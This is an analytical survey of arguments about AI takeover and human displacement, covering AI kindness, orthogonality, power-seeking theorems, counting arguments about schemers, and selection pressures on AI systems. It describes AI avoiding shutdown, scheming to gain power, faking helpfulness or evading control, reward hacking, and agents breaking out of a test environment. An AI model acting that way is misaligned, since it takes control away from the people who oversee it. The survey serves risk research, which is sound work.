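If sparing people takes only a billionth of an AI's resources, the AI might do it even if it cares about them only slightly. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024) describes a debate on this between Soares and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano thinks it plausible that AI will be at least somewhat kind to people, as people are to animals.

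Christiano argues from the example of humans, the only highly intelligent species we know, who spend far more than a millionth of their resources on helping weaker creatures get what they want. AI models learn from human writing, and developers reward them for appearing kind, so they might acquire similar concerns. A mind with many different preferences is also more likely to have one that favours people. Christiano therefore sees no good reason to be confident that an AI's concern for people would be below one part in a trillion. He still thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, because conflict or rapid industrial growth could kill them even if the AI had some concern for them.

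In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares compares people with the horses that survived after machines took over their work. Those horses are alive because some people like having them around. An AI that liked having people around might spare them too, but Soares thinks nobody knows how to give an AI that preference.

Soares replies to Christiano that there are many ways to care about people, and most of them would not go well for us. An AI might grant people's wishes before they had the wisdom to choose well, or change people into something it liked better. Soares doubts that even humans have the kind of concern Christiano describes. If we met a less developed alien species, we might want to teach it the meaning of friendship instead of helping it get what it already wanted.

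Christiano replies that people trying to help someone usually stop if that person hates the help. An AI would not need a perfect theory of human wishes to notice that people do not want to die. This seems right, and Soares moved slightly towards the view that an AI might keep people alive but alter them. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the supplement to Soares's later book with Yudkowsky, still concludes that it is "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone".

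An AI that cares a little about people may still not help them. If it cares even slightly about the survival of existing people, it may be willing to give up a billionth of its resources for them. But if it cares about happy minds in general, it might instead use those resources to run a much larger number of happy digital minds, which it would value more than saving the existing people.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) assumes that misaligned AI has already taken power and tries to estimate how much slight concern for people would protect them. Keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually use. If the AI expected to use those resources for ten billion years, for example, a month would be about one part in 120 billion of that time.

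Even so, slight concern might not be enough if the AI was impatient, since a month's delay would then matter much more. Competing AI systems might each be unable to accept the delay. An AI might also neglect a very small priority, as large organisations do. People care about birds at least slightly, but the dusky seaside sparrow still died out.

Redwood Research estimates about an 85% chance that AI would have some concern for people, and about a 20% chance that slight concern would not be enough. Together these give about a 70% chance that slight concern would exist and be enough to protect people from the industrial expansion. But an AI might also kill people to help its takeover succeed, and slight concern would do little to prevent that. Overall, Redwood Research guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average and have a 25% chance of causing extinction.

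These figures are judgements, and the post calls them very speculative. A commenter who accepted much of the reasoning put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10–15%. Nobody has a measurement or theory that could settle the disagreement.

The calculation of the Earth's share of sunlight is sound, but it doesn't show that AI will care about sparing people. That is a hope, and human kindness is some evidence for it. Even if AI did care, this would mainly reduce the risk of extinction, because people could be kept alive in a shelter and still have lost control of everything else.

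### Does intelligence bring moral insight?

Some people expect more than slight concern. They think a superintelligence would understand morality better than we do and would therefore treat us well. The argument usually relies on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. It has four steps:

1. There are moral truths.
2. A sufficiently intelligent being would discover them.
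3. Discovering them would move it to act on them.
4. The moral truths forbid displacing people.

If all four are true, the orthogonality thesis is false, because a very intelligent agent could not have a goal such as turning the Earth into computers.

*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a forum post, gives moral realism about an 85% chance of being true. It adds a wager that if realism is false, nothing matters, so it would not be bad if everyone died. The post gives this wager a 50% chance of failing, which leaves a 7.5% chance that realism is false and the wager fails.

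The wager does not help predict what AI will do. At most, it gives people a reason to ignore the possibility that realism is false when they decide how to act, and their doing so would not make an AI kinder. The 85% covers only the first step, and the other three need their own support. If each of those had an 80% chance of being true given the steps before it, the whole argument would have about a 44% chance of being sound.

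The second step is plausible if moral truths resemble mathematical ones, since AI already proves theorems that people could not. But nobody can check a moral conclusion the way a computer checks a mathematical proof, so developers could not easily tell whether a system had discovered a moral truth or made a mistake.

The fourth step is also uncertain, because even perfect moral insight might not protect humanity's place in the world. A being that cared impartially about everyone's happiness might conclude that it should replace people with happier minds. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, say there are some arguments for regarding human extinction as the ethically best outcome, although they do not advocate this view and note that extinction might not involve harming anyone.

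### Two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon reduce the standard case for existential risk to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both, but argue that "intelligence" means something different in each. This is their main argument, and it does not depend on moral realism.

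In the first premise, they argue, "intelligence" means general intelligence, like a human's but greater. A person with general intelligence can step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may decide that the child's enjoyment matters more than winning. In the second premise, the orthogonality thesis, "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal. If the two premises are about different abilities, the conclusion does not follow from them.

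Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about AI assume that such a system could realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could win by bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it could not also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. They argue that if it can think widely enough to take over the world, it should also be able to think about its own goals.

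The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks a superintelligence would be unable to understand ethics. But an AI could have all of these thoughts and act on only some of them. If it wants to win, the thought that it cannot win if someone turns it off will affect its plans, but the thought that some things are more important than winning will affect them only if it also wants to do what is important. The case for risk can therefore use general intelligence in both premises, as long as a mind can understand a moral reason without acting on it.

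Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such a mind is possible. Immanuel Kant thought that greater rationality brings both moral insight and the motivation to act on it. David Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Müller and Cannon acknowledge that an AI might have moral insight without moral motivation, but say anyone who relies on this possibility has to defend it. They also point out that people do reflect on their goals and change them.

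People begin with sympathy, guilt and a wish for others' approval, and these motives can lead them to reject a cruel goal when they reflect on it. An AI might lack these motives, so human moral reflection is only limited evidence about what it would do. Even in humans, moral knowledge often has little effect. Salib and Goldstein point out that factory farming is legal and common even though many animals can suffer, and that many consumers will pay only a little to prevent the suffering.

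To show that moral insight will protect people, one has to show that it would reliably motivate every powerful AI. Nobody has shown this, and there is a risk if it might fail to motivate even one of them. Protection through moral insight is therefore a hope, which depends on a disputed theory of ethics, a disputed theory of motivation and the assumption that morality favours protecting people.

None of this makes hostile AI likely, because the orthogonality thesis is only a claim about which minds are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* rightly objects that people defend this modest claim and then argue as if they had shown that dangerous goals are probable. The fact that someone can write a chess program that plays to lose doesn't mean the next one will. An AI system's goals depend on its training, and developers are trying to train systems that help people. They do not always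 succeed, as the agent that learned to go to the coin's old location shows.

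## Whether capable agents seek power by default

If developers fail to give an AI system harmless goals, instrumental convergence is the most general reason to expect it to seek power. Some people object that this projects human ambition onto machines: people may seek power because evolution favoured ancestors who did, and AI systems have no such ancestors. Carlsmith replies that the argument rests on how useful power is, not on human nature. He takes another version of the objection more seriously, which is that developers can deliberately train systems not to seek power, as evolution never did, and that this might not be very hard.

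Researchers have tried to make the argument exact with several theorems, which are the closest thing to a mathematical basis for fearing displacement. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves the best known of them.

### A small decision problem

Suppose an agent will end up with one of n outcomes, and one of these is shutdown. It first chooses whether to shut down. If it doesn't, it can go on to any of the other n − 1 outcomes. It always heads for the outcome with the highest reward. We don't know the rewards, so we treat each one as an independent random number between 0 and 1. Every outcome then has the same chance, 1/n, of being the best, so:

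P(the best outcome lies beyond shutdown) = (n − 1)/n

If an agent is equally likely to aim for any of three outcomes, one of which is shutdown, it will avoid shutdown two times in three. With a hundred outcomes, it will avoid shutdown 99% of the time, because shutting down would rule out the other 99. The agent doesn't need to fear death or value its own existence for this to hold.

The result doesn't depend on drawing the rewards at random. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, use the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. Suppose the player can die at once, reach a cherry or reach an apple, and that a goal gives these outcomes the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible goals:

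| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Die |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Die |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Survive |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Survive |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Survive |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Survive |

Two goals favour death. Swapping death's value with the cherry's or the apple's in each of them produces four different goals that favour survival, so twice as many goals favour survival as favour death. The same is true for any three different values.

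### The general theorem

Turner and colleagues use Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which trains systems with rewards. The model has a finite set of states and gives the probability that each action will lead from one state to another. At each step, the agent gets a reward that depends on its state. A reward one step later counts γ times as much, where γ is between 0 and 1. An optimal agent always acts to get the largest expected total.

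The power of a state is how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the largest expected total reward the agent can get starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent cannot change. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step. Suppose again that the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in shutdown gets the same random reward at every step, so its power is 1/2. If it can move to either of two states and stay there, it gets the better of two random rewards, and its power is 2/3. With nine states, its power is 9/10. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve many different goals, and need not involve control over anyone.

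The theorem compares two actions where the options that follow one contain a copy of the options that follow the other. For example, one door might lead to a room with two exits, and another door to a room with the same layout plus a third exit. The agent must also have no other way into either room. Shuffling any goal's rewards among the states in every possible way produces a set of goals, and the theorem is that at least as many of these goals favour the door with more options as favour the other door.

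Few real environments contain exact copies, but the condition is easier to meet if the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, because then only the states where it could settle forever matter. Shutdown is one such state, and if the agent could settle in at least two others, avoiding shutdown tends to be optimal in the same sense. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost reaches a single final state, while one who stays alive can still reach thousands.

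Even in this model, an optimal agent does not always seek power. Suppose one road leads to a crossroads from which the agent can reach three towns, and another road leads straight to two of them. In an example like this, Turner and colleagues calculate that the first road gives more power, 3/4 compared with 2/3. But two-thirds of the time, the best town is one of the two on the direct road, so going by the crossroads would be a detour.

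### Theorems about less perfect agents

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes an earlier theorem by Benson-Tilsen and Soares about an agent that divides resources among separate regions of its world. The later theorems are meant to be closer to real AI systems.

Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that the agent is optimal and require only that it is "retargetable", meaning that changing its settings can change which outcome it brings about. If every setting that leads to death corresponds to n different settings that lead to survival, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival. The agent can be as simple as a program that takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting and dies only if the number is 1. A program that dies at every setting is not retargetable.

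Turner and Tadepalli apply this to Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult video game that starts the player in one room of a temple. An early learning algorithm called DQN was so bad at exploring that no reward could have taught it to leave that room. A better algorithm can find a sword several rooms away, so a developer can make it leave by rewarding the sword more than the key in the first room. They speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable and therefore tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world.

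This is the most direct link between the theorems and growing capability, but developers who can point a retargetable system at many goals can also point it at a safe one. The theorem relies on a count of the available settings, and that count doesn't determine which setting developers choose.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, bring in training. Many different goals can explain the same good behaviour in training, as with the agent that learned to go to the coin's usual location. Suppose such an agent enters a situation unlike any in its training, where it can either shut down or carry on. The rewards that its goal gives to these new states had no effect on its behaviour in training, so we can swap them and still have a goal that fits the training data. Let n be the number of states beyond shutdown that the agent could keep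 returning to often enough to matter. For every compatible goal that favours shutdown, at least n others don't, so:

share of compatible goals that favour avoiding shutdown ≥ n/(n + 1)

This is the same fraction as in the small decision problem, except that n no longer includes shutdown. If n is nine, the fraction is at least 90%.

Krakovna and Kramar list the simplifying assumptions behind this result. The agent must learn a goal, and training must pick that goal at random from those compatible with the training. The world must have finitely many states, the agent must be unable to reach any training state from the new situation, and it must give enough weight to later rewards. Rewards also can't be negative. If every step of operation brought a negative reward, shutting down would prevent further losses, and many more goals would favour it.

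### Would training pick a goal at random?

The theorems don't predict what trained systems will do unless training is about as likely to produce one goal as another. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that training may favor some goals, because designers try to specify good rewards. They add that it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also caution that trained systems are rarely optimal, that real agents usually see only part of their environment, and that the theorems do not prove that a superintelligence would seek power.

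Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines a person who can either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who strongly prefers to help. If we swapped the values of the two outcomes, the person would prefer robbery. If we add blackmail and murder to the outcomes, most ways of shuffling the values among them favour a crime. But this doesn't mean the person could easily have become a criminal, because people don't acquire their values by shuffling, and neither do AI systems.

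Thorstad also describes "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states. An agent that enters it counts sheep and can never leave. Suppose a developer replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland and makes Dreamland bigger than the rest of the agent's world. By the same theorem, most shuffled goals now favour going there. If real agents would do this, developers have an easy way to make them harmless. Otherwise, the original theorem may not predict how real agents behave either.

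The natural reply, which seems right, is that an agent with goals in the outside world would find all the sheep-counting states equally useless. But then a thousand such states should count as one outcome, so n depends on which differences the agent cares about. The precise fraction therefore doesn't hold, though the qualitative point does, because shutdown would still defeat many goals in the outside world.

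The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope have attacked counting arguments more generally. Their target was the claim that training will probably produce "schemers", systems that pretend to be aligned so that they can gain power later, because more goals are compatible with scheming than with honesty. They compare this with a neural network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems, even though almost all the functions that fit those examples give nonsense elsewhere. Each problem has 19,999 possible answers, so a function chosen at random from those that fit would get about one in 20,000 of the other problems right.

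This refutes the inference from "most functions that fit the data do X" to "training will probably produce X". It doesn't show that training produces the goals developers want. The coin agent also generalised in an orderly way, but to the wrong goal.

Turner came to share the criticism. Turner's essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* describes the two power-seeking papers as irrelevant counting arguments. The essay doesn't claim that scheming is impossible, and it sets aside systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous agents.

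Evan Hubinger, a researcher who had used counting arguments, agreed that counting functions is invalid, but said he had meant counting the ways to set a network's parameters. Turner answered that nobody understands those well enough to count them. In the comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, one reader accepted that light training on human preferences probably wouldn't produce a schemer, but put the chance at about 5%, not 0.1%. When the discussion turned to training systems for a very long time to achieve results in many different situations, Turner replied that people who train for agency might well get it. Developers now train models to carry out long tasks by themselves, so his reply applies to many of the systems that people worry about.

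Another commenter argued that the gap between theory and practice should not reassure us. If a system would be misaligned even when training worked perfectly, flaws in the training are unlikely to fix it, just as errors in the equations of motion are unlikely to help a rocket reach the Moon. This is a good argument where the theory predicts misalignment, but the power-seeking theorems predict it only for agents whose goals are spread evenly over the possibilities, and perfect training would not produce such agents.

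### What power is worth to an agent

Tarsney asks what we could predict about an agent if we knew only that it has some goals, not what they are. The agent maximises expected utility, meaning that it chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average value. It has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. When an agent with random goals chooses between two positions, convergence is "weak" if it is at least as likely to choose the one with more power as the other, "strict" if it is more likely to, and "absolute" if it is practically certain to.

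If the more powerful position offers every option the other does and more, convergence is strict but not absolute, because the agent may have no use for the extra option. If the position improves the agent's chances whatever its goal, as more money or computing power might, convergence is absolute. The agent would then accept a small enough risk to reach that position.

Most real choices involve trade-offs, and then it may be unclear which position gives more power. Suppose there are four outcomes and the agent can have one of two tools. The first tool rules out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second raises the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. Here is what the tools are worth to two agents:

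| Agent's goal | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid one terrible outcome (value 0; the others are worth 1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Achieve one wonderful outcome (value 1; the others are worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agents choose different tools, so we can't say which tool gives more power without knowing something about their goals. Tarsney uses this kind of example to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with random goals will choose.

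The prediction is much better when an agent could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome it likes, or something close to it. No position is worth more than absolute power to an agent that maximises expected utility. Whether the agent would try to gain it depends on its chance of success and the value of its present position. Suppose success would lead to the best possible outcome, worth 1 to the agent, and failure to the worst, worth 0. If the agent's present position is worth 0.6, it gains on average by trying only if its chance of success is above 60%. If its present position is worth 0.99, it needs a chance above 99%. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be relatively uninformative in a world with many competing powers, where nobody can hope for absolute power and trying to gain more power is risky.

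One agent's power also doesn't always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings, which gives each of them absolute power over the pizza. If they disagreed and refused to give way, only one of them could have that power. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would usually gather resources at the expense of others, but say that nobody yet understands formally when this happens.

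Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also studies agents with random desires and reaches a less alarming conclusion. Gallow finds that rational choice favours options that leave less to chance and options that preserve the agent's present desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds some tendency to keep options open, but denies that disempowering people would serve it, since this could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. Trying to take over the world might also leave a great deal to chance, so the bias against chance could count against it. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the tendency to preserve desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals.

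### Systems that don't maximise anything

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) questions whether AI systems will be maximisers. A system can tend to produce a result without taking every opportunity to do so. A thermostat keeps a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and a better one might also control the windows. Something close to a true maximiser would rebuild the house, pay for research and start a mining empire to keep the temperature right. A robot that tidied a house by following a huge number of "if this, then that" rules would have no reason to look for strange new ways of keeping it tidy.

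Companies want systems that can work out how to reach an objective, which favours something like maximisation. But if maximisers cause unpleasant surprises, customers have a reason to avoid them. Grace compares them to employees who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways, and says employers often prefer people who follow rules. Customers' reluctance only discourages problems that they notice and that affect them, and Grace accepts that companies will probably build systems with more agency than is good for society.

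Some researchers expect systems to become maximisers by correcting their own inconsistencies. Grace replies that a system with circular preferences among fruits could adjust one preference and remain just as inconsistent. In 2022, Grace also described a possible future in which most demand is for systems that transform inputs without trying to change the world. METR has since measured a large increase in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. These longer tasks require a system to follow a plan for a long time, but they don't require it to be willing to sacrifice everything else to that plan.

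Grace's objection applies only partly to Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, because the theorem doesn't require the system to maximise anything. But it does require that some settings would make the system avoid shutdown, so it doesn't cover a rule-following robot that could never work out how to stop people from switching it off.

### How much power would a system seek?

An agent that seeks some power may not seek enough to displace anyone. Thorstad separates three claims:

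- Power would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently and catastrophically disempowered.

The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, which doesn't follow from the other two. Thorstad would benefit from more money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system with similar concerns might gather resources without harming anyone. It might even avoid shutdown to benefit humanity or save the whales.

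People usually defend the third claim informally, by arguing that companies will deploy misaligned systems. But misaligned systems can be harmless, as a system that valued green tea slightly too much would be. In one of the more worrying examples, an agent rewarded for having few dry tomato plants in view put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Thorstad replies that such examples come from simple systems with crude rewards, and that language models are much better at interpreting what people mean. He told GPT-4o that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

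That answer is good evidence that the model understood the moral problem, but weak evidence about how a system would act after long training to get results, because a system with bad goals would have strong reason to give the same answer.

Thorstad is right that neither the theorems nor the informal argument establishes the third claim. But the risk can be serious even if most agents don't seek power. Tarsney notes that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough reason to worry. The objections show that a particular mathematical argument for danger is incomplete. They don't give a principled reason to expect safety, and nobody has proved that trained agents will not seek power.

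### Evidence that could settle the question

Mathematical results show that if an agent reliably maximises a fixed goal, and we have no reason to expect that goal to favour one outcome over another, the agent is at least as likely to choose a position that offers more options as one that offers fewer. How far this applies to real systems depends on which goals training produces, how single-mindedly the systems pursue them and what they would sacrifice for power.

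To test Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, researchers could train a hundred agents on the same task from different random starting points, then offer them shutdown in an unfamiliar situation where the formula gives each agent at least a 90% chance of avoiding it. If only five avoided shutdown, at least one of the theorem's assumptions would be wrong for that kind of training. Repeating the experiment with more capable agents would test Turner and Tadepalli's speculation that power-seeking grows with capability.

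Researchers could also block the routes to power that agents used in training. A maximiser would look for new ones, while a system like Grace's rule-following robot would not. Researchers could test how far an agent would go by offering it more access or resources in ways that increasingly interfere with its task or harm the people it works for. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, which shows that trained systems sometimes take access that nobody meant to give them. But a single incident can't show how common this is or whether the agents would have done the same for most other goals.

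Tarsney finds the theory most predictive when an agent could gain near-absolute power, but this is also the hardest case to test. Researchers can't safely offer a system real control over the world, and a system capable enough to take control might recognise that a simulated offer isn't real.

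## Whether competition could displace people without any misbehaving AI

AI systems might displace people without seeking power, if companies and governments that hand work to AI do better than those that don't. This could happen even if every system does its job, and training systems to accept shutdown would not prevent it.

### Selection without intent

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will favour AI systems that behave selfishly. The argument starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection:

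- **Variation:** individuals differ from one another.
- **Retention:** later individuals resemble earlier ones.
- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others.

None of these conditions requires genes. AI meets all three because companies use many different systems, build new ones from old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

"Selfish" here means that a system's behaviour helps it spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. If one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, and a rival tells its agents not to get caught, the rival's agents have more options. They will sometimes earn more, and other companies may copy them. People will also hesitate to switch off a system that runs a power grid, so it is likely to last longer than a standalone system that they can easily switch off.

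Hendrycks also argues that competition has already made AI less safe. Engineers could inspect the rules that the chess program Deep Blue followed in 1997. Developers later gave up that transparency for neural networks, which perform better but nobody fully understands. This is good evidence that developers will trade some safety for performance. It is weaker evidence that they will end up with selfish systems, because customers wanted better performance but few want an agent that deceives them.

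### The Price equation

Hendrycks cites the Price equation as the mathematical basis for the three conditions. Let z be how much of some trait an individual has, and w the number of copies it leaves in the next generation. A bar marks an average over the population, and Δ marks a change from one generation to the next. Then:

w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures selection and is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. E(w × Δz) measures the average difference between copies and their originals, counting each original once for every copy it leaves. The equation divides any change in the average trait into the part due to selection and the part due to imperfect copying.

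Suppose half of all AI agents bend rules (z = 1) and half keep them (z = 0). Each rule-bender leaves 1.2 copies and each rule-keeper leaves 1, so the average is 1.1. The covariance between z and the number of copies is 0.05, and if copying is perfect, the share of rule-benders rises by 0.05/1.1, from 50% to about 54.5%. Their share passes 90% after 13 generations.

If developers catch one in ten of the new rule-benders and retrain them to keep rules, the copying term becomes −0.06. This outweighs selection, so the share of rule-benders falls to about 49%. If developers do this every generation, the share settles at 40%. If they catch more than one in six every generation, rule-bending dies out, even though it still benefits any agent they miss.

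Because the Price equation is true of every population, it can't determine on its own which traits will spread. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, calls it "simply a mathematical equivalence relation" and notes that a full study of how a population changes needs further assumptions. Under the same equation, honesty would spread if rule-keepers left 1.2 copies each and rule-benders left 1. The formal core of Hendrycks's argument is therefore sound, but it doesn't establish that selfish systems will leave more copies.

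### People do much of the selecting

Cowen complained about this gap in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023). Hendrycks had put the probability of doom above 80%, and Cowen asked for a model to justify that figure, since evolutionary biology and economics have many such models. He wanted it to include two simple facts: people keep and recommend AI systems that please them, at least in the early days, and they can reward a system according to its results, as they do with employees.

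Boudry and Friederich make a similar objection in *The Selfish Machine?*, using dog breeding as an example. Dogs vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of offspring, so they meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. But people decide which dogs breed, and they often kill those that attack people, so many breeds are now gentle and obedient. Undirected selection makes animals selfish, but when people direct it, the result depends on what they want, and some breeders have wanted fighting dogs. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems could become very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision.

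Hendrycks had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that a company under pressure picks the system that keeps it in business, which may not be the one its managers would prefer. People also can't breed out a trait they don't notice, and once they depend on a system, it may be too late to replace it. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish. For natural selection to explain such selfishness, it would have to build up over many generations without designers noticing and acting. The disagreement is largely about how well people can notice which traits they are selecting.

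### A model of the kind Cowen wanted

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, November 2026) presents a model that includes human choices. Each copy of an AI system either helps people, which takes a fraction c of the resources it could use to multiply, or uses all of them to multiply. Copies in the same family share software and equipment, so in each cycle of training and use, a failure hits all of them at once with probability p. After a failure, people restore a helpful copy with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. AI systems may also be able to restore themselves, and h is their capacity to do so divided by people's.

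Helping people slows a family's growth in normal times but works as insurance. If AI systems can't restore themselves and people restore only helpful copies, a completely unhelpful family dies out at the first failure. Growth compounds, so families that help some of the time can overtake ones that never do. If restoration is all that people offer, selection favours this share of helpful behaviour:

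share = p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

The formula applies when s is above 50%, and a result below zero means no help at all. Suppose the chance of a failure is 2% per cycle and helping costs 5% of a copy's resources:

| Chance that people restore a helpful copy (s) | AI's capacity to restore itself, relative to people's (h) | Share of helpful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 40% |
| 90% | 0 | 28% |
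| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 23% | 0 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 |

The incentive can therefore disappear before AI systems become fully independent. In the fourth row, AI systems' capacity to restore themselves is less than a quarter of people's capacity to restore them.

Cowen's point about pleasing people also holds in this model. If people reward helpful copies in normal times too, and the extra reward makes up for the output those copies lose by helping, selection favours complete helpfulness. With s at 90% and a 5% loss of output from helping, a reward worth 6.25% of a copy's normal output is enough. But someone has to tell helpful systems from unhelpful ones, and because everyone shares the benefits, people have a reason to leave that work to others. If people judge helpfulness imperfectly, very strong penalties can favour systems that fake it or evade control.

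Lo and Zhao find that selection can favour some helpfulness in AI, but too little for people to survive. They prove the theorem about helpfulness, but they assume that unhelpful AI activity reduces human population growth. Nobody has measured the quantities in the formula for real systems.

### A shrinking share of a growing economy

Even if AI spreads faster than anything people do, people don't necessarily end up with less. Suppose human-run activity makes up 99% of an economy and grows at a continuous rate of 3% a year, while AI-run activity makes up 1% and grows at 10%. After t years, the human share is:

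share = 99 / (99 + e^(0.07t))

| Years | Human share | Human-run activity | Whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 75% | 4.5 times as large | 5.9 times as large |
| 100 | 8% | 20 times as large | 240 times as large |

AI runs most of the economy after about 66 years. But the part that people run never shrinks in absolute terms, and after a century it is about twenty times its original size. If the supply of everything people needed could grow with the economy, they would be far richer than before.

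A falling share displaces people only if something they need is in fixed supply, or if they receive it in proportion to their share. Land, for example, is in fixed supply. Suppose people and AI-run businesses always spend the same fraction of their income on land. After a century, land costs 240 times as much, but people's income has grown only twentyfold, so they can afford about a twelfth of the land they had. To grow the same amount of food, they would need twelve times the yield. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees gains from trade, not that people can afford land. Political influence might also depend on share. If it were proportional to spending, people could be twenty times richer and have only 8% of the influence.

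The arithmetic is certain, but it doesn't determine who owns the businesses or the land. People might own the AI-run businesses and receive their profits. They might already own the land and refuse to sell it, or pass laws that reserve farmland for food. The growth rates might also change long before a century has passed. An argument from this example to displacement has to show that people would lose both their property and their power to make such laws.

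### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues try to show how competition could displace people without any misbehaving AI. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society that could run without people.

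Workers have received about 60% of US national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the country's output. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. Governments need taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which has given them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even dictatorships depend on their people's cooperation. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

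An idea's dependence on people also limits how much harm it can do. An ideology that ruins the communities that adopt it tends to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this limit would weaken if AI systems could keep such an ideology going without human followers.

People could vote for protection against being replaced, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic and political influence depend on each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, and the resulting rules let them replace more workers. A company or country that refuses to replace workers may fall behind its rivals.

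The argument that competition could displace people rests on claims about how societies work, supported by history rather than formal proof. It does not prove that institutions would abandon people once they stopped needing them. Democracies support pensioners who no longer work or fight, which suggests that votes and moral convictions can protect people who aren't economically useful. But pensioners live among workers and soldiers who expect to grow old themselves, and so have a reason to support them. Nobody knows how well that protection would last if the whole population were no longer needed to work or fight.

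Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse. Jedlička argues that people notice what is happening to them and organise against it, so gradual displacement without serious opposition would be historically unusual. Borrowing a comparison from a history of military technology, Jedlička says an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

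Resistance might well change the outcome, but strikes work only while employers still need the strikers, so opposition that waits until AI has replaced them loses one of its main sources of leverage. Jedlička also doesn't predict a peaceful correction, and suggests that the most serious disruption might come from social conflict over AI before the most advanced systems exist.

### Aligned systems and an unsafe society

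If Kulveit and colleagues are right, aligning every AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent displacement. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) makes the more general claim that alignment "does not compose", meaning that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole.

One example is a program that sends police to the areas with the most recorded crime. Officers record more crime wherever they patrol, so the program sends even more of them there. Researchers have shown that this loop can keep escalating even if every record is accurate. In another, AI helps many people write legitimate applications or public comments. The office that receives them had relied on the effort of writing to limit how many arrived, and now it can't keep up with them.

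Großmann also cites an experiment with AI models that developers had trained to follow a written set of ethical principles. Organisations of several such agents met business goals better than single agents did, but their solutions did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann acknowledges that none of the cited group studies shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

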